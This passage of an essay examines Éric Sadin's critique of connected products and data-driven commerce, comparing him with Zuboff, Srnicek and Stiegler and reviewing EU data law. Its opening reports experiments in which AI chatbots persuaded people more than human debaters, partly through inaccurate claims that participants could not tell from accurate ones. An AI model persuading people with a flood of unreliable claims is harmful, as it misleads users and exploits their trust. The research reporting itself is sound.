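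Three further experiments measured opinions by having participants rate a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it with an AI or a human persuader, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, whom the researchers paid to prepare and rewarded for success. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. Across all four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

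These results support Sadin's belief that chatbots can influence people, but suggest a different explanation from his. The AI wrote replies of almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it no longer outperformed debaters they had specially coached. The number of factual claims it made in a conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12, and across the experiments this number predicted persuasion very closely. The quantity of information seems to have mattered more than finding the right words for each person. However, the researchers had told the AI to rely on information, so a chatbot told to tailor its language might work differently.

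The participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and found both about equally persuasive. This gives some experimental support to Sadin's idea of aletheic power. It should also worry shoppers, because a chatbot can have the authority of truth even when it is wrong.

Sadin argued that systems that address one person are more powerful than undifferentiated advertising. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found something similar in politics. In the two survey experiments reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, with 19,145 participants, seven AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

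The sly influence that Sadin described to *Libération* may owe part of its strength to people not knowing about it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers showed some participants a card before the chat, which disclosed that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and gave its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion by at least two points on each of the 60 policy issues tested, while a label had only a small effect. A chatbot that displayed its instructions to sell mattresses would presumably sell fewer of them, but the word "sponsored" alone might change little.

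None of these experiments measured shopping. Hackenburg and colleagues mention earlier research in which AI persuaded people to make purchases, but their own participants gave away a bonus they had just received, which is easier than spending wages. A convincing test of Sadin's claim would randomly vary whether a chatbot had a product to promote and measure what people then bought with their own money. It would also need a group who saw the same product in an ordinary advertisement.

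Such a test might find larger effects than the political research suggests, because a shop needs a customer to stay persuaded only until the payment goes through. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. Its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading is a problem for a political campaign, which needs voters to stay persuaded until election day. An agent with access to a customer's accounts can complete a purchase within seconds of persuading them, although the customer may still return the product.

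## Rival theories, objections and Sadin's call to refuse connected products

Sadin worries less about hasty purchases than about people losing the habit of deciding, which separates him from three writers who described the same economy at about the same time. The American social scientist Shoshana Zuboff set out her theory of surveillance capitalism in a 2015 article and in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler wrote of an "industry of traces" in *La Société automatique* (2015), and the economist Nick Srnicek published *Platform Capitalism* in 2017. In 2022 *El País* wrote that Sadin had been writing about such surveillance for years before Zuboff named it, a line his publisher uses in its publicity. His first book on the subject does date from 2009, but that doesn't show that he influenced her.

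### Zuboff, Srnicek and Stiegler

Zuboff begins with data that a company does not need for its service. A search engine must read a query to answer it, but it can also keep the spelling mistakes, the time and the place. She calls this extra material "behavioural surplus". Companies use it to predict what people will do and sell the predictions to other businesses. Predictions are most reliable when the company helps make them come true, so companies also learn to steer behaviour. One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a 2016 phone game in which players hunt for creatures in real streets. Shops and restaurants paid to become locations in the game, which brought players to their doors.

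Zuboff explains better than Sadin who pays. In his dandruff example it isn't clear who pays, whereas in hers the restaurant pays for the visitor. Her definition is also narrower, because it leaves out a company that uses data only to improve its own product, such as a lamp that learns when its owner wakes up. Sadin's criticism also covers the lamp, because its owner gets used to letting a machine make a small decision.

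In *Gesellschaft der Übergriffe*, an essay in the German magazine *Multipolar*, Leyhausen (2025) sees a deeper difference between Zuboff and Sadin. Zuboff traces digital power to commercial interests, while Sadin thinks that surveillance can exist in any society and that ordinary people also surveil one another. Leyhausen adds that conformity is a by-product for Zuboff and the aim of the whole project for Sadin. The first contrast fits Sadin's 2009 book better than his later work. By 2016 he had put commerce at the centre, and in 2025 he told Libération that technology companies develop AI solely to make profits.

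Srnicek focuses more on who owns the equipment. He argues that a long decline in the profitability of manufacturing pushed companies towards data as a source of growth. The winners own platforms, digital infrastructures that connect groups such as drivers and passengers or advertisers and readers. A platform becomes more useful as more people join it, so a few owners tend to take most of the market. Srnicek's account fills the gap in Sadin's example of L'Oréal's mirror, since the owner of a platform connecting mirrors with hotels could charge for the introduction.

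Srnicek also covers connected objects unrelated to anyone's private life. Rolls-Royce charges airlines for the hours its jet engines run and uses sensors in the engines to help plan maintenance. The idea of an industry of life doesn't help explain that business, but it is more useful for understanding why someone would want a machine to choose her breakfast, a question Srnicek mostly leaves aside.

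Stiegler, who died in 2020, is the closest of the three to Sadin. The traces in his phrase are the records people leave when they click, travel or write messages, which networks capture and process automatically. His main concern was the loss of knowledge, which he called proletarianization. A weaver whose skill is built into a power loom no longer needs the skill and eventually loses it, and Stiegler thought digital systems were doing the same to the knowledge of how to live and think. This concept gives a clearer account of how judgement might weaken than Sadin's remarks about flattery and comfort do.

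Stiegler also reached a different practical conclusion than Sadin, who shares his fear but has much less hope for the machines. Stiegler titled one section of his book "Pharmacologie des 'big data'", after the Greek *pharmakon*, which means both poison and remedy. He wanted people to use the time that automation saves to regain knowledge, and he proposed an income to support them while they did.

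### From a suggestion to Hannah Arendt

Sadin's central moral argument is that digital systems anticipate what people will want and steer them towards it, so people act less spontaneously and judge less for themselves. He draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea that neutralizing spontaneity is one of the main marks of totalitarianism. Negro considers this use of Arendt the most significant contribution of the 2016 book.

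Sadin had worked out the first step in *La Société de l'anticipation* (2011). As Leyhausen summarizes it, users think they are giving the orders, but the system has already determined what they can click on. Her example is a mostly legendary story about Walmart, which supposedly found in the 1990s that customers bought nappies and beer together on Saturdays and moved the shelves closer together. A 1992 analysis for another chain, Osco Drug, did find that people bought the two together in the early evening, but Osco did not rearrange its shops. Companies can certainly anticipate what customers will do, and they spend a great deal on it, but it is much less clear that this changes what people buy, as Amazon's experience with Alexa showed.

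For the second step, Leyhausen usefully distinguishes will from intention. A person has an intention to go to the supermarket this afternoon, but raising a family or developing a talent takes will, through years of hesitation and failed attempts. Software handles intentions well because they are small and definite. Sadin fears that people will come to want mainly what a system can deliver at once. There is some evidence that unused abilities decline. In a 2020 study of 50 drivers, Dahmani and Bohbot found that those who had relied more on satellite navigation had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. When 13 of them were retested three years later, those who had used it most in the meantime had declined most. The study was small and covered only one skill, and a driver who can no longer read a map may still be able to decide where to go.

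The third step applies Arendt's idea to a very different setting. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), she described how the concentration camps destroyed people in stages. The regime first put them outside the law, then made it impossible for them to act on their conscience, and finally destroyed their spontaneity, by which she meant the power to begin something new. Sadin uses only the last stage. Even if every totalitarian regime attacks spontaneity, not everything that weakens it is totalitarian, since boredom and routine weaken it too.

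Sadin partly recognizes the difference. In *L'Ère de l'individu tyran*, as quoted in Ouellet's *Réflexion sur la subjectivité numérique à partir d'Éric Sadin* (2023), he describes a new totalitarianism that arises among the multitude, without a ruling clan organizing it from above. Five years after that book, he told Libération that the fashionable word "technofascism" was simplistic, because fascism requires authoritarian rule and the imposition of a single order. The same objection applies to his own use of "totalitarianism". Arendt's later book *The Human Condition* (1958) would have suited him better. In it she feared that modern societies might reduce people to predictable behaviour without terror, and remarked that the trouble with behaviourist theories was that they could become true.

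Sadin's argument is weakest where it links commercial suggestions to lost autonomy. A passenger whose car proposes a hotel can ignore the suggestion. She loses a little autonomy if she can't tell that the hotel paid for it. People lose more if refusing costs them money, as it might with an insurer that sets premiums using toothbrush data. A warehouse worker who must follow a system's instructions has the least choice. Sadin ranks incitement, prescription and coercion on one scale, but a hotel advertisement doesn't become an order by being more accurate.

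Sadin's best reply is that the damage accumulates. In his 2018 book, quoted in *Technocritique and its limits* (Sutherland, 2025), he accuses these systems of "pushing us to act as quickly as possible" and of discrediting the time that human examination takes. It is plausible that someone who accepts dozens of small suggestions a day gets less practice at deciding, but she might also save her attention for decisions she cares about more. Only studies that followed people for years could show which effect is more common.

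People may also comply because of their circumstances. The writer Cory Doctorow (2023) asks whether material circumstances, more than arguments, explain why people believe conspiracy theories, and suggests that living amid real corruption makes them vulnerable. The same question applies to shopping. A tired parent who accepts the first grocery list an app proposes may have no time to do otherwise, and would regain little autonomy by deleting the app.

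### Prophecy, comfort and class

Negro finds Sadin's diagnosis apocalyptic and says Sadin repeats it almost like a mantra. Sutherland, a media scholar at the University of Southampton, similarly complains that Sadin uses phrases such as "for the first time in history" about so many events that it becomes hard to see what is new about the present. Sutherland also objects that Sadin takes the boasts of Silicon Valley's entrepreneurs at face value and credits competing, often cynical companies with a common purpose.

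Some of these objections fail. Sutherland himself thinks events have largely confirmed Sadin's pessimism, and credits him with predicting in 2018 that chatbots would become almost the only interface between people and reality. As for the common purpose, Sadin described to Libération a coalition of interests in which technology companies want profits, politicians want growth, employers and public institutions want lower costs, and billions of users want an easier life. These groups need no shared plan. But the complaint about boasts is serious, especially for the industry of life, because a company that tells investors it can profit from every moment of the day has good reason to exaggerate.

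Pizarro Contreras raises a more philosophical objection. Sadin treats autonomy as the most important human attribute, yet he also says that a perennial human passion for comfort led people to build AI. If both belong to human nature, Sadin needs to explain why autonomy should take priority. Pizarro Contreras imagines a businessman who makes money from apps and enjoys spending it with his family and friends, and asks why this man should give up his career because of a philosopher whose books he finds tedious. Sadin's arguments don't appeal to anything the man already wants.

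Sadin offers what amounts to an answer in the introduction to his 2025 book, where he argues that the Industrial Revolution took away work in which people had used their hands and minds. Workers at first accepted the loss to survive. In the twentieth century, they came to accept better housing, paid holidays and more spending money in exchange for their abilities. On this view, the appetite for comfort partly compensates for lost autonomy, so the two are not equal parts of human nature.

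Sadin's own fable weakens this answer. The nightingales have never seen a factory, yet nearly all of them give up their songs. Sadin suggests that every living thing would probably prefer a comfortable corner of the nest. He also writes that people never recover the abilities they give up, except at the margins and through fierce determination. This makes it hard to see what his readers could achieve. Navarro, the reviewer in À contretemps, senses that Sadin hardly believes in his own demands any more. Navarro also thinks Sadin idealizes the past, and points out that the old French school with its chalk and blackboard taught obedience as well as critical thought.

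Ouellet, who teaches at the Université du Québec à Montréal, accepts most of Sadin's diagnosis and extends its commercial side. He describes a "capitalism of catharsis", in which platforms let isolated people express their anger. The anger changes nothing politically, but it produces more activity for the platforms, so people sustain the system they say they hate. Sadin's examples of scales and mirrors involve profiting from a user's wish for comfort, and Ouellet's account adds moments when a platform can profit from her hostility.

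Ouellet mainly objects that Sadin's analysis leaves out social class. People do not face the monetization of existence on equal terms. A wealthy family can buy a watch from a company that makes its money from hardware, while a poorer one may buy a cheap television whose maker profits from advertising. In his 2025 introduction, Sadin does mention delivery riders, call-centre staff and badly paid data labellers, and says that the convenience of others depends on them. But he still writes mostly about a "we" who gave in to comfort, a group unlikely to include delivery riders.

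### Medical and practical benefits

Sadin grants that connected products save time, but he barely acknowledges that the time saved might be worth having. His nightingales say that automata will free them for other activities, and he adds drily that nobody ever found out which activities. In an interview that Leyhausen cites, he takes his medical example from hospital management, where he says consultants who know nothing about care speed up the "flow" of patients. He does not consider how a sensor might help a patient.

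Continuous glucose monitors are a good test of Sadin's argument, since they do almost exactly what he fears. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes and sends the result to a receiver or phone, which can warn the wearer to act. In the DIAMOND trial, published in 2017, 158 adults with type 1 diabetes who injected insulin either wore a monitor or continued with finger-prick tests. After 24 weeks, the standard measure of long-term blood sugar had fallen by 1.0 percentage point in the group with monitors and by 0.4 in the other. Someone with better-controlled diabetes is freer to plan her day, so in this case the machine's instructions increase her autonomy.

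The case for ordinary fitness trackers is weaker. In a trial published in 2016, 471 overweight or obese young adults followed a weight-loss programme, and after six months researchers gave some of them a wearable tracker. After two years, those with trackers had lost an average of 3.5 kilos and the others 5.9. Since 2024 the American company Dexcom has also sold a glucose monitor without prescription to people who do not use insulin. It uses nearly the same technology as the monitors for people who do, but for a healthy buyer it is much closer to Sadin's industry of life. Sadin could have distinguished between these users and still kept most of his criticism.

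### Refusal and the law

At the end of the 2016 book, Sadin asks readers not to buy or use certain connected products. He claims that refusing to buy them has great political and even civilizational significance. Negro calls this an idealist illusion that treats citizens as mere consumers, and thinks it expresses a wish more than a political programme. The French scholar David Forest, whom Sutherland quotes, goes further and argues that Sadin unwittingly returns to the anti-political language of the technology companies by leaving people to manage their own affairs.

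Refusal can work commercially, because an industry that needs a sensor in the bathroom earns nothing from a bathroom without one. In January 2015 Google stopped selling the first version of Google Glass, its camera spectacles, after bars had banned them and the press had mocked the people who wore them. The price of 1,500 dollars was also a drawback. But public distaste delayed camera glasses only until a company made them cheaper and harder to notice. By 2025 Meta and its partner EssilorLuxottica had sold two million pairs that looked like ordinary Ray-Bans.

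Refusing is also harder for some people than for others. The sociologist Antonio Casilli (2024) makes this point in the title of *Digital 'detox' is a form of class privilege*. A professor can leave her phone at home, but a courier who does so loses his job. The French filmmaker Benoît Labourdette, in *Caring for Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the posture of refusal is vain and doubts that Sadin keeps road maps in his car. If he doesn't, Sadin is inconsistent, but his objection to connected scales could still be right.

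Sadin's later proposals are more collective. Ouellet reports that in *Faire sécession* (2021) Sadin wants public money to support self-governing groups and suggests taxing financial transactions and large companies, starting with the digital giants. Ouellet agrees but finds the proposals thin. He doubts that local groups can stand up to global companies without the nation state, which Sadin hardly analyses. In February 2025, during the French government's AI summit in Paris, Sadin organized a counter-summit in the city where employees, journalists and cultural workers described what AI was doing to their jobs. He admitted to *Libération* that the momentum then faded. He therefore ended his new book with seven demands and seven types of action, and said people had two or three years to act before it was too late.

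The publisher's outline of that book also lists a chapter called "Pour un luddisme de notre temps" ("For a Luddism of our time"), though the Spanish edition's table of contents does not. The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, often targeting the machines of employers who cut wages or made shoddy goods. Because they acted together, their example answers Negro better than an individual decision not to buy a watch does. The word is still contentious in France. In June 2025 the sociologist Franck Cochoy published a plea for "anti-Luddism", and Bonanni (2025), in *Les êtres humains sont-ils des machines comme les autres ?*, accused social scientists like him of doing the AI industry's marketing.

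Sadin does not reject law as such. Sutherland shows that he appeals to natural right and to human integrity and dignity, and that he calls prohibitions necessary for any viable life in common. In his 2025 introduction, Sadin regrets that political leaders did not demand an outright ban on generative AI. This helps explain why another chapter of the book is titled "La grande illusion de la régulation". He objects to the existence of some products, and regulation only sets conditions for their use.

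European Union law already sets many conditions on the use of personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, the man with the connected scale can obtain a copy of his weight records and in many cases have the company delete them. The company must stop using his data for direct marketing if he objects, and it generally needs his explicit consent to process his health data. For serious violations, authorities can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

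The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, deals directly with connected products. Users can obtain, free of charge, the data their products generate and have the manufacturer send it to another company, such as a repair firm or the maker of a rival app. That company may not use the data to profile users unless the service they asked for requires it. The largest platforms, which EU law designates as "gatekeepers", cannot receive data this way. For products that come onto the market after 12 September 2026, the act as adopted also requires a design that gives users easy access to the data, and direct access where relevant and technically feasible.

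These rights give users real power to interrupt the sequence from sensor to offer at several points. But they depend on users knowing about them and taking the trouble to use them, and Sadin's "user king" has no wish to complain. The Data Act also has an economic purpose that supports his suspicion of governments. When the European Commission proposed it in 2022, it said that companies never used 80 per cent of industrial data and predicted 270 billion euros of additional GDP by 2028. By helping data move between companies, the law may give people more control while also giving the industry of life more data to work with.

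In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to both laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would treat data as personal only for a company that could reasonably identify the person, so the GDPR might not apply to a firm that received sleep records without names. The sociologist Dominique Boullier (2021), in *Internet des objets*, had already called for a public debate about whether and how to build a network of connected things, a question that comes before any rules about the data. Sadin also wants that debate, but he has already concluded that people should refuse connected products. Neither the GDPR nor the Data Act gives buyers a general right to a scale or television that works fully offline. Such a right would make refusal much easier for people who need the appliance but do not want the connection.
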